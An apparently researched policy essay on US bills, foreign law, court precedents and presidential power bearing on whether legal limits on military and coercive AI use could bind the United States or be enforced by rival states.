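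Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) covers weapons that use AI to recommend targets as well as to attack them. It would hold a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. A bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam focuses on designing weapons so that people can understand and stop them. The committee adopted much of it into the defense bill, but Kelly still voted against the defense bill, citing its cost of more than $1 trillion.

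The House passed its own defense bill in July. According to Just Security, it would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 with rules on human responsibility, testing and human intervention, and to set up a program for reporting AI incidents. The bill leaves most of the content to the Pentagon, so the rules would still be a policy that officials can revise. A separate House bill by Representative Don Beyer, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would put any use of force involving AI under human command responsibility, with some exceptions.

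None of these rules appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate had gotten only as far as a July 27 motion to take up its bill (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), from mid-October, still compared the House's bill with the committee's. Congress often finishes the defense bill in December or January, so some of the AI provisions could soon pass.

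On November 30, the Pentagon set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for Congress, which must authorize it. Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) reports that the officials in charge also wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't act.

### Surveillance and force at home

Limits on coercion at home could give American citizens a personal stake in restraint, which a promise to foreigners does not. The committee's surveillance ban covers monitoring, tracking, profiling and targeting people in the United States. But it exempts anything done "in accordance with applicable provisions of law", so it may forbid little that isn't already illegal.

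Coons and Reed had added a requirement for a warrant based on probable cause, but the committee dropped it. Even their version ended with the same exemption. Slotkin's bill deals more directly with mass surveillance. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from her office describes the bill as an explicit ban that would reinforce existing protections, including those against tracking people only because of what they say or whom they meet.

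These bans apply only to the Defense Department, so the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security could still use AI in ways the military couldn't. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally keeps soldiers out of law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. The act has limited presidents partly because they would need many soldiers to control a country, but a small civilian agency with capable AI might be able to do it without soldiers.

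The surveillance limits also depend on where people are. The military could use the same system to profile another country's leaders, and none of these bans would apply.

### Anthropic and the limits in a contract

A company that supplies AI to the military can set its own limits by contract. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop these limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military work. The Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI instead.

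OpenAI said that its contract also had limits, but the published limit on autonomous weapons applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. One such policy is Directive 3000.09, which the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite less than four months later.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against the company. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling required the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms. The dispute encouraged work in Congress on the Senate limits. Senator Coons's office (2026) criticized the government for threatening companies that refuse to do something illegal.

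A supplier's refusal gives a rival only a weak guarantee, because the government can find another supplier. But because the dispute became public, foreign governments learned which limits the Pentagon wouldn't accept. They might never have learned this from a classified directive.

Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons wouldn't have protected other states from coercion anyway. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that the US military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The raid was clearly coercive, but neither limit would have ruled it out.

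### Europe and China leave the military out

The European Union's AI Act, the best-known general law on AI, bans some coercive domestic uses, such as harmful manipulation, social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. But it doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

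The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 members, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States was among the first to sign. The convention does not cover national defense. Governments may also exclude activities that protect national security, provided these respect international law and democratic institutions. Ratifying the convention would therefore do little to limit the American military's use of AI.

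China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Its Data Security Law leaves the regulation of military data to the Central Military Commission, which publishes few of its rules. Foreign lawyers therefore can't look up what the army may do with AI, although they can read the rules for companies that offer chatbots.

Chinese diplomats have addressed military and coercive AI more directly than Chinese law has. In a 2021 position paper, China urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and in 2023 it said it opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. These statements address the right problem, but they are only declarations, like China's nuclear promise of 1964.

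### A law on weapons and a law on coercion

The gap is clearest when the Senate committee's text, the most detailed of the American proposals, is applied to particular acts.

| Possible use of AI | Would section 1647 forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Software decides by itself to launch a nuclear weapon | Yes |
| An autonomous weapon kills without appropriate human judgment | Yes, if it meets the definition |
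| The president orders a nuclear strike on an AI system's advice | No |
| A non-lethal cyberattack disables a rival's early-warning network | No |
| The president threatens that attack to win a concession | No |
| Officers approve thousands of targets proposed by AI | Probably not |

The last case is close to what happened in the 2026 war with Iran. A Pentagon official said in a sworn declaration that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work that sent more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Just Security asks whether people can exercise judgment when they must check hundreds of AI recommendations under time pressure. The answer matters for protecting civilians, but the target state would still be under attack even if every officer had unlimited time and made no mistakes.

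One part of section 1647 would require systems to operate consistently with international law and applicable treaties, which might give a rival's adviser some hope. The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against other states, except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, so an AI attack that violated the Charter could arguably violate the section too. But weapon systems would have to meet this requirement only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the executive branch's own lawyers would decide whether an attack counted as self-defense. The section also wouldn't cover economic pressure or, in many cases, a non-lethal cyberattack.

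The senators were mostly trying to prevent accidents, protect civilians and keep commanders in control. They also wanted the military to have an advantage, and Reed said when he introduced the bill that American forces need every tactical and technical advantage to win. Better testing serves that aim because commanders can use a reliable weapon with more confidence. Testing should also make accidental war less likely, which benefits the rival too, but it doesn't protect the rival from a deliberate attack.

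No state is known to have a law that forbids using an AI advantage to coerce other states, and a secret law would not reassure other states because they would not know about it.

The laws that come closest to forbidding military or coercive uses of AI don't mention AI. Japan's Article 9 renounces the threat or use of force in international disputes, whatever the weapon. Germany's constitution prohibits acts intended to disturb peaceful relations between nations, and since 2017 German criminal law has covered acts of aggression that clearly violate the UN Charter. A German leader could in principle go to prison for using AI to attack another country, but probably not for using a lead in AI to extract trade concessions without attacking.

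## Can a foreign state enforce another country's AI law?

Suppose Congress enacts the Senate committee's ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and a rival government later believes that the Pentagon has given an AI system that power. The rival could sue in an American court or go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states. It would almost certainly fail in both, probably before any judge considered whether the United States had broken its own law.

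### The barriers in an American court

American courts are open to foreign governments in principle. In 1964 the Supreme Court said that they turn away only governments that the United States doesn't recognize or is at war with. The rival could therefore sue over the AI system in peacetime, but not during a war.

A rival state suing in a US court would need standing, which means showing an injury that the Pentagon caused and that a court order could repair. A missile launched by mistake would injure the rival, but a lawsuit would be useful only before the launch. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a feared injury must be "certainly impending". It rejected a challenge to a surveillance program because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was going to intercept their messages. A rival would have similar trouble proving what software runs inside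 a classified command system.

The rival would also need a right to sue, which the committee's bill gives to no one. The best substitute is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets people wronged by a federal agency ask a court to review its action. Foreign governments can sometimes use it. In 2002 the Canadian province of Manitoba sued the Interior Department over a plan to pipe Missouri River water across North Dakota, because it feared the water would carry harmful organisms into Canada. In 2005 a judge ordered the department to study the risk further. But Manitoba was challenging a public project with public documents.

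The act also limits sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in 1976. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, lets claimants seek court orders against federal agencies, but not money damages. It doesn't cover decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion, or "military authority exercised in the field in time of war". The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president isn't an agency under the act.

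The rival would therefore do best to challenge the Pentagon's decision to install the system. The wartime exception could well cover commanders who use the system in a war, but it probably wouldn't cover officials who approve software at the Pentagon in peacetime.

Even if the rival cleared these barriers, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence when disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the responsible department must claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger of such harm. If the case can't go on without the secret evidence, the judge dismisses it. Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, said that the CIA had seized him by mistake and held him in Afghanistan. An American appeals court upheld the dismissal of his lawsuit on these grounds in 2007, although much of his story was already public.

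Secrecy has also kept Americans from enforcing a law in a case involving nuclear weapons. A peace group in Hawaii wanted the Navy to study the environmental risks of storing them at a local base. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any there, and in 1981 the Supreme Court held that judges therefore couldn't check whether it had followed the law. The Pentagon could likewise refuse to confirm or deny that its launch system uses AI.

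### Three governments that sued and lost

Under the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, police must tell foreigners they arrest that they can contact their consulate. Officials in Virginia never told Angel Breard, a Paraguayan whom a jury later convicted of murder, and Paraguay sued them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Breard v. Greene* on April 14, 1998, the day Virginia planned to execute him. The justices found that the convention doesn't clearly give a foreign country the right to challenge a conviction. They added that the Constitution's Eleventh Amendment protects American states from lawsuits by foreign countries. Paraguay's consul couldn't sue on Paraguay's behalf under the main civil rights statute either, because the statute only lets a "person" sue and a country doesn't qualify.

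The ICJ had asked the United States to delay Breard's execution, and the secretary of state had asked Virginia's governor to wait. The Supreme Court said the choice was the governor's, and Virginia executed Breard that night.

Germany tried the following year, after Arizona had executed Karl LaGrand, a German citizen, in February 1999 and scheduled his brother Walter's execution for March 3. Germany went to the ICJ on March 2, and the ICJ ordered a delay the next morning. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to enforce the order, partly because Germany had filed with the Court within two hours of the scheduled execution and because the United States apparently hadn't waived its immunity. Arizona executed Walter LaGrand that day. In 2001 the ICJ ruled that its order had been legally binding and that the United States had violated it.

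The closest precedent for the AI case is a lawsuit by the Marshall Islands, where the United States detonated 67 nuclear weapons. In 2014 the country asked a federal court to declare that the United States was breaking its duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Writing for an appeals court in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States*, Judge McKeown (2017) rejected the case. The duty wasn't self-executing, meaning that American courts couldn't enforce it unless Congress passed a law to carry it out. The Marshall Islands therefore lacked standing, because no court order could repair its injury. McKeown also treated disarmament talks as a political question, and warned against putting judges "in the role of nanny to the executive".

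The rival would have a better case than the Marshall Islands in one respect, because a ban on AI launch decisions is a definite rule that already binds American officials, while the treaty calls for talks on "effective measures", which is vague and depends on other countries. But a judge would still have to supervise the Pentagon's control of nuclear weapons, and McKeown cites a scholar who suggests that even a precise arms control duty might be too sensitive for courts.

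### Winning in The Hague and losing in Texas

Mexico did better at the ICJ than Paraguay and Germany. In the *Avena* case of 2004, the court ruled that the United States had to review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans whom officials hadn't told about their consular rights. President George W. Bush then instructed state courts to comply, but Texas courts refused to reopen the case of one prisoner, José Medellín.

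In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the United States had a duty under international law to follow the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruling. But it held that neither the ruling nor the president's memorandum bound Texas courts, because Congress had passed no law to give the ruling effect. The justices read the UN Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ judgments against it, as a promise that the country's political branches would act later. If they don't, the winning state can complain to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Texas executed Medellín that August.

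Mexico lost even though the American president wanted to comply. The rival would be dealing with a president who had probably approved the breach.

A treaty that American courts can enforce might not stay enforceable. When a treaty and a federal statute conflict, American judges follow whichever is newer. In Breard's case, the consular convention had been in force since 1969, but a 1996 statute restricted hearings for prisoners who hadn't raised their claims earlier in state court, so the statute prevailed. Congress could similarly end the domestic effect of a treaty on AI and nuclear weapons with a sentence in a defense bill. The treaty would still bind the United States internationally, but American judges would follow the statute.

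### German courts give international rulings more weight

In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that German judges must take the ICJ's consular rulings into account. It sent back the cases of foreign prisoners whom police hadn't told about their consular rights, because the lower court hadn't considered those rulings. Congress would probably have had to pass a law for prisoners in the United States to get the same result.

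The later-in-time rule is also weaker in Germany. The constitution ranks the general rules of international law, such as the ban on aggressive war, above ordinary statutes, so the Bundestag can't override them with a newer law. It can still override most treaties, which rank only as statutes.

Foreigners can also get a fuller hearing. Relatives of Yemenis who died in an American drone strike asked German courts to make the German government act against the use of Ramstein Air Base, which relays signals for the drones. They partly won on appeal in 2019, but a higher court reversed that decision. The Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in July 2025, but held that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad if their case is closely enough connected to Germany and they face a serious danger of systematic violations of international law.

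A foreigner might persuade German judges to examine a military activity that American judges would refuse to consider. A rival government would benefit less from this, because German administrative courts generally require claimants to show that the state may have violated their own rights.

### When a statement becomes a promise to other states

At the ICJ, the rival would have a more basic problem, which is that breaking an American statute doesn't by itself wrong another country. Congress addresses its statutes to Americans, and international courts generally treat a state's domestic laws as facts about what the state does, not as commitments to other states.

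A state may be able to turn a domestic law into an international duty by asking other countries to recognize it. In 1955 Austria passed a constitutional law declaring permanent neutrality, then notified other governments and asked them to recognize it. Many lawyers think this gave Austria an international duty to stay neutral, although others disagree.

A spoken promise can be enough. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the ICJ in 1973 over atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to appear and kept testing despite the court's interim order to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia. In 1974, the French president and his ministers announced that the tests planned for that summer would be the last in the atmosphere. Australia's attorney general thought these statements gave his country no legal protection.

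In *Nuclear Tests* (1974), the International Court of Justice held that a state that declares something publicly and intends to be bound has a legal duty to keep its word, even if no other state accepts the promise or gives anything in return. France had publicly said it would stop its atmospheric nuclear tests, so it had a duty to stop them and couldn't simply change its mind later. For that reason, the judges voted nine to six to end the case without deciding whether the tests had been legal.

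France kept this promise, but it gave up little because it had already prepared to test underground. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the case, suggests that nuclear powers might well have ignored an unfavorable ruling. When France announced more underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the ICJ to reopen the case. The judges refused because the earlier judgment covered only tests in the atmosphere. Judges could read a promise about AI launch decisions just as narrowly.

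In *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on clarifying international law, drew ten principles from the French case and others. A president, prime minister or foreign minister can bind a state by declaration, but only in clear and specific terms, and if the scope of the promise is in doubt, it should be read narrowly. The state can't revoke the promise arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on the promise's own terms, how far other states have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. A country with a new and decisive lead in AI could at least argue that its lead was such a change.

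In 1995 the five main nuclear powers made public assurances to countries without nuclear weapons. Those countries doubted that the assurances were binding, and the commission thought the wording justified their doubts.

The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi has a similar weakness, because affirming a need for human control is closer to stating an opinion than making a promise. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they "will maintain human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions. That sounds more like a commitment, but they presented it as long-standing policy, and an American lawyer could argue that policies can change.

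The United States can't use its own laws as an excuse for breaking a binding promise. For treaties, this rule is in Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 46, a state also can't escape a treaty by arguing that its own law didn't allow the official to make it, unless the violation was obvious and the domestic rule was of fundamental importance. The United States never ratified this convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

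The ICJ applied the exception narrowly in 2002, when Nigeria argued that its head of state had signed a border agreement with Cameroon without the required domestic approval. The judges replied that countries have no general duty to keep track of each other's constitutional law. In 1952, a Colombian foreign minister sent Venezuela a diplomatic note about disputed islands. The note was later found invalid under Colombian law because he had lacked the authority to send it, but the commission points out that Colombia hasn't denied that the note binds it internationally.

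The two kinds of law can therefore give opposite answers about the same conduct:

| What the United States has done | Can its courts enforce it? | Does it owe the rival a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a statute | Yes, for a claimant who clears the barriers | No |
| Ratified a treaty that isn't self-executing | Not until Congress passes a law | Yes |
| Ratified a treaty, then passed a conflicting statute | No, they follow the statute | Yes |
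| Made a clear public declaration, intending to be bound | Probably not | Yes |

### A court that needs the defendant's consent

Even a country with a good claim can bring it to the International Court of Justice only if the other country has consented. States can consent to a single case, accept a treaty that sends disputes to the court, or agree in advance to be sued over most legal questions. The United States gave that general consent in 1946, with exceptions.

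In April 1984, Nicaragua used the United States' general consent to be sued at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to bring a case over the mining of its harbors and American support for the contras, rebels who were trying to overthrow its government. Three days earlier, the United States had tried to exclude disputes about Central America from that consent. The ICJ let the case continue because the United States had promised to give six months' notice before ending its consent. The United States then stopped taking part and in 1985 announced that it was withdrawing its general consent.

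In June 1986 the judges ruled that the United States had used force illegally and owed Nicaragua compensation. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, the United States vetoed the resolution. A new Nicaraguan government, friendlier to Washington, dropped the claim in 1991 without having received any compensation under the judgment.

The United States hasn't renewed its general consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and China hasn't given one. When the Marshall Islands sued all the nuclear powers there, six of them, including the United States and China, ignored the case because they don't recognize the court's jurisdiction, according to Conan in *Pacific News Minute*. An AI treaty could include a clause sending disputes to the ICJ, but a state can withdraw from that too. In 2018, Iran won an interim order against American sanctions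 under a 1955 friendship treaty, and the United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty.

### Could Americans enforce the law for the rival?

A foreign government doesn't need to win in court if Americans enforce the law for their own reasons. An officer whom the Pentagon punished for refusing to connect the AI system would have a concrete injury, and might get a hearing that the rival couldn't. American groups have also sued over foreign policy, as conservationists did in the 1980s to make the government act against Japan for exceeding whaling quotas. The Supreme Court heard their case in 1986 but ruled, by five votes to four, that the law left the decision to the secretary of commerce.

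Officials sometimes act when courts don't. In 2004 Oklahoma's governor commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, one of the Mexicans in the *Avena* case, partly because of the ICJ's ruling. Military officers must refuse clearly illegal orders, and a statute makes such orders easier to recognize. General John Hyten, then commander of America's nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would tell the president if a launch order were illegal. But if an AI system could launch nuclear weapons by itself, there might be nobody in Hyten's position to object, so the people installing the system would have to refuse earlier.

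Nicaragua's experience shows the value and limits of this kind of protection. In October 1984 Congress barred American intelligence agencies from funding the contra rebels' war. White House staff secretly kept them supplied, partly with profits from selling arms to Iran. After a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales in November 1986, investigators found the payments and Congress held televised hearings. Prosecutors won several convictions, but appeals courts overturned two of the most prominent, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people in 1992. The law made the operation harder to run and more damaging when it came out, but didn't stop it. Congress also changed its mind, approving $100 million for the contras in 1986.

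A public law can at least help the rival learn what kind of state it is dealing with. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the United States is reliable. A reliable United States has a 5% chance of appearing to break the law in a given period, because of mistakes or false reports. How much the rival learns depends on how likely it would be to see an unreliable one break the law:

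| Chance of seeing an unreliable United States break the law | Chance it is reliable if the rival sees no breach | Chance it is reliable if the rival sees a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 10% | 51% | 33% |

A clean record is somewhat reassuring to a rival when breaches are easy to see, but it is almost no evidence of compliance when they are hard to see. AI in a nuclear command system would be very hard to detect. Congress already requires a report on whether the United States is keeping its arms control agreements, but the executive branch writes it and routinely finds that the country is complying.

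A visible breach would tell the rival much more, but possibly so late that preventive war looked like its only protection.

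## Will courts restrain a president on national security?

A US court might hear a case from an American officer whom the Pentagon punished for refusing to connect an AI system to nuclear weapons, though it wouldn't hear one from a foreign government. The judges might then have to decide whether Congress can limit how a president uses the military. The Supreme Court has several times ruled against presidents who claimed national security or emergency powers, most recently in February 2026. But most of those rulings came months or years after the president acted, and the Court has never stopped a president from attacking another country.

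### Three categories of presidential power

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Lawyers mostly cite a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about them:

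| What Congress has done | The president's power | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the act | Greatest: the president's own powers plus all that Congress can delegate | Congress approves AI-run cyberattacks on a particular enemy |
| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain, a "zone of twilight" | The president threatens a rival with an AI attack that no statute mentions |
| Forbidden it | Lowest: the president's own powers minus any that Congress has over the subject | Congress bans AI launch decisions and the president orders one anyway |

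A president who defied an AI statute would be in the third category. Jackson wanted judges to be cautious when such a president claimed a power that Congress can't limit. He had defended the seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941 as Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, but he refused to count what he said then as legal authority.

The president's best argument would be that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Jackson accepted that Congress can't take away this command. But only Congress can provide an army to command, and its power to make rules for the armed forces may also cover some command decisions. A ban on letting software launch missiles looks like such a rule.

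Executive lawyers could also quote Jackson's opinion. He said he would give presidents "the widest latitude of interpretation" when they turn force against the outside world. He ruled against Truman partly because Truman had seized steel mills at home, so his reasoning supports a law on domestic surveillance more strongly than it supports a law on using AI against other countries.

An older case is more favorable to Congress. In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration told captains to seize ships coming from French ports as well. In 1804 the Supreme Court made Captain George Little pay damages for seizing a ship that had come from a French port, even though he had followed orders. So judges have enforced a statute against a president's wartime instructions, but only after the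 seizure, and the officer who followed the instructions had to pay.

### Who has won, and how long it took

The main cases before 2025 don't divide neatly into brave courts and timid ones.

| Case | What the president had done | Congress's position | Winner | Time from act to final ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Curtiss-Wright* (1936) | Banned arms sales to Bolivia | Had authorized the ban | President | 2½ years |
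| *Youngstown* (1952) | Seized steel mills | Had provided other methods | Steel companies | 8 weeks |
| *Dames & Moore* (1981) | Suspended Americans' claims against Iran to free hostages | Hadn't objected | President | Under 6 months |
| *Hamdan* (2006) | Set up military trials for terrorism suspects | Had required different procedures | Prisoner | 4½ years |
| *Boumediene* (2008) | Held foreigners at Guantánamo Bay without full court review | Had approved | Prisoners | 6 years |
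| *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) | Refused to list "Israel" as the birthplace of Americans born in Jerusalem | Had ordered it | President | Over 12 years |
| *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) | Banned most travel from several countries | Had passed a broad immigration law | President | 9 months |

Executive branch lawyers like to cite *Curtiss-Wright* because the opinion calls the president the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations. But the president in that case was enforcing a law passed by Congress. Justice Jackson pointed out in 1952 that the opinion suggested a president might act abroad without authorization from Congress, but not that he might violate its laws.

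*Zivotofsky* is the only case in the table in which a president defied a statute and won. Chief Justice John Roberts, who dissented, said the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of Congress in foreign affairs. But the majority relied on the president's power to recognize foreign states, which has little to do with launching missiles. Defenders of a clear AI ban would therefore have a stronger position than the losing side had in most of these cases.

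An unclear ban could lose that advantage. In *Dames & Moore*, no statute directly allowed the president to suspend the claims, but the justices treated related laws and Congress's long acceptance of similar deals as a form of approval. A president who cited the crisis clause in the Senate committee's AI rules could claim to fall in Jackson's first category rather than the third.

Even a defeat may not last. Congress authorized a new system of military trials less than four months after *Hamdan*.

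### Judges and attacks abroad

In July 1973 Judge Orrin Judd ordered the Nixon administration to stop bombing Cambodia, ruling that the bombing was illegal because Congress hadn't authorized it. An appeals court suspended his order before it took effect. Justice William Douglas restored it on August 4, and the other Supreme Court justices overruled him the same day. The bombing ended on August 15 because Congress had set that date by law.

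People harmed by an attack have done no better when they sued afterwards. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that President Bill Clinton's administration had linked to chemical weapons. The owner denied the link and sued. In 2010 an appeals court in Washington rejected the case, ruling that judges couldn't second-guess a president's decision to attack a foreign target. A court would give the same answer to a rival state that sued after its early-warning network failed.

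The current record is similar. Since September 2025, American forces have been attacking boats that the government accuses of carrying drugs. A year later the attacks had killed 234 people, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'* (2026), and civil liberties groups were still suing to see the memo that explains why the government thinks the attacks are legal. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reported that the administration had said releasing its legal justification would harm national security. On September 30, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer ordered the government to show him the memo.

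NIAC Action, an Iranian-American group, sued in September 2026 to have the war with Iran declared unconstitutional because Congress never approved it. Hurowitz (2026), in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*, describes the suit as an attempt to stop the war after Congress had just failed to do so. Since Vietnam, judges have usually dismissed such suits without deciding whether the war was legal.

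### Four rulings from 2025 and 2026

In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that judges probably can't block a policy for the whole country when an order protecting the people who sued would be enough. Challengers can still seek broader protection through class actions. The limit should matter less for military AI than for immigration, because an order to disconnect one launch system protects everyone.

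In October 2025 Donald Trump sent 300 National Guard troops to Chicago under a law that covers rebellions and cases where "the regular forces" can't carry out federal law. A judge blocked the deployment on October 9. The Supreme Court left that order in place on December 23 by six to three, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025). The majority thought the law probably applied only where the president could have used the regular military. *Supreme Court Blocks A National Guard Deployment To Illinois* (2025) notes that the Court's decision, *Trump v. Illinois*, was an emergency order and not a final ruling.

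The tariff case was a bigger loss for the president. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. On February 20, 2026, the Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law does not authorize tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. By then the government had collected them for about a year, and Trump announced a new global tariff under a different law the same day.

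In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent and let presidents dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). On the same day, it stopped Trump from dismissing a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). If Congress set up an independent commission to check that the military obeys an AI law, the president could probably dismiss its members under *Slaughter*, unless the Court treated the commission like the Federal Reserve.

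ABC News' *Despite losses for Trump, Supreme Court enhanced presidential power* (2026) concludes that the Court's term strengthened the presidency overall. The mix of rulings is worse for AI restraint than the count of wins and losses suggests, because the president lost on taxing imports and using troops in an American city but won more control over the officials who might object to an order.

### What *Trump v. United States* changed

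In 2023 prosecutors charged Trump with conspiring to overturn the 2020 election. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. United States* (2024) gave former presidents a protection from prosecution that depends on the kind of act:

| Kind of act | Protection | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a core power that belongs to the president alone | Absolute | Pardons, dismissing senior officials, recognizing governments |
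| Other official act | At least presumptive | Pressing the vice president over his official duties |
| Unofficial act | None | The Court named none of the charged acts |

To overcome the presumption, prosecutors must show that applying the criminal law to the act would pose no "dangers of intrusion" on the executive branch. Judges may not ask why the president acted, or call an act unofficial just because it allegedly broke a general law. The Court left open whether the protection for the middle category is also absolute.

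The ruling also limits prosecutors' evidence. They can use the public record to show that a president performed an official act, but they cannot probe the act with testimony or private records from the president or advisers. Justice Amy Coney Barrett refused to join this part, arguing that the jury in a bribery case has to hear about the official favor as well as the payment.

Courts have not settled which category an illegal AI attack would fall into. The opinion lists command of the armed forces among the president's duties, but not among its examples of exclusive powers. Because Congress also makes rules for the military, Jackson's reasoning would put a breach of an AI statute in the middle category. Barrett thinks Congress can sometimes criminalize a president's official acts, provided the statute covers the president. The case won't settle the question, since prosecutors dropped it after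 Trump won the 2024 election.

Dissenting in *Trump v. United States*, joined by two colleagues, Justice Sonia Sotomayor (2024) pointed out that the Constitution gives members of Congress limited immunity and presidents none, and that it expressly allows the prosecution of officials whom the Senate has removed. When Gerald Ford pardoned Richard Nixon in 1974, both men evidently thought prosecutors could charge a former president. She warned that the ruling creates a "law-free zone" around the president, who could order the Navy's SEAL Team 6 to kill a political rival and never face trial.

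Roberts replied for the majority that the Constitution has no clause on the separation of powers either, yet judges enforce it. He dismissed the assassination example as fearmongering and thought it more likely that each president would prosecute the previous one. He argued that a president who expected prosecution might be too cautious to do the job.

The dissent in *Trump v. United States* has the better case on constitutional text and history. Even Delahunty and Yoo concede in *The Presidential Immunity Decision* that Roberts's reasoning ran against both, and Yoo is one of the best-known defenders of presidential power. The majority's worry about revenge prosecutions is reasonable, but a rival state would like a president to hesitate before ordering an illegal attack.

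### Illegal orders are still illegal

The ruling protects a president from prison but doesn't make the president's orders lawful, and the majority says that courts may still declare that a president acted without authority. The ruling also doesn't stop lawsuits against the officials who carry out an order. The steel companies sued Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, and judges could still order a secretary of defense to disconnect an AI system. In *Immunity After Trump*, Schmidt treats court orders, damages and criminal liability as separate ways of holding officials to the law.

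Most scholars think subordinates can still go to prison for obeying a criminal order, according to Just Security's *Military Law Despite Presidential Immunity*, though the ruling leaves some room for doubt. Morrison (2025) explains in *All the President's Men* that the doubt arises because, if Congress can't restrict a core power at all, it can't punish the people who help the president use it. That would matter a great deal if a later Court decided that military command was a core power.

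Pardons are a more immediate problem. A president can pardon federal crimes, including military ones, as soon as someone has committed them, even before any charges. The Hill's *Supreme Court immunity ruling raises questions about military orders* notes that a pardon doesn't cover state crimes, but an AI attack on another country would seldom break a state's law. An officer who obeyed a criminal order would still have to trust the president to sign the pardon. The president could easily do so, and would have a reason to, because he or she will need other officers to obey later.

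Trump has discussed such pardons openly. In October 2026, *Trump Renews Talks of Pardoning White House Staff* (Radcliffe, 2026) relayed a report that White House lawyers were considering them for junior officials, possibly including some involved in military matters. The White House had not confirmed this. In November, Trump was asked whether he would pardon everyone in his administration if Democrats threatened to prosecute them. He said he would if he needed to (Political Wire, *Trump Says He'll Use Preemptive Pardons*, 2026), and cited Joe Biden's preemptive pardons as a precedent.

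### Do presidents obey court orders?

Presidents have usually obeyed the Supreme Court when it ruled clearly against them. Truman gave back the steel mills on the day of the ruling, and Nixon handed over the Watergate tapes in 1974. Eight days after the Court's order, Trump announced that he was withdrawing the National Guard from Chicago.

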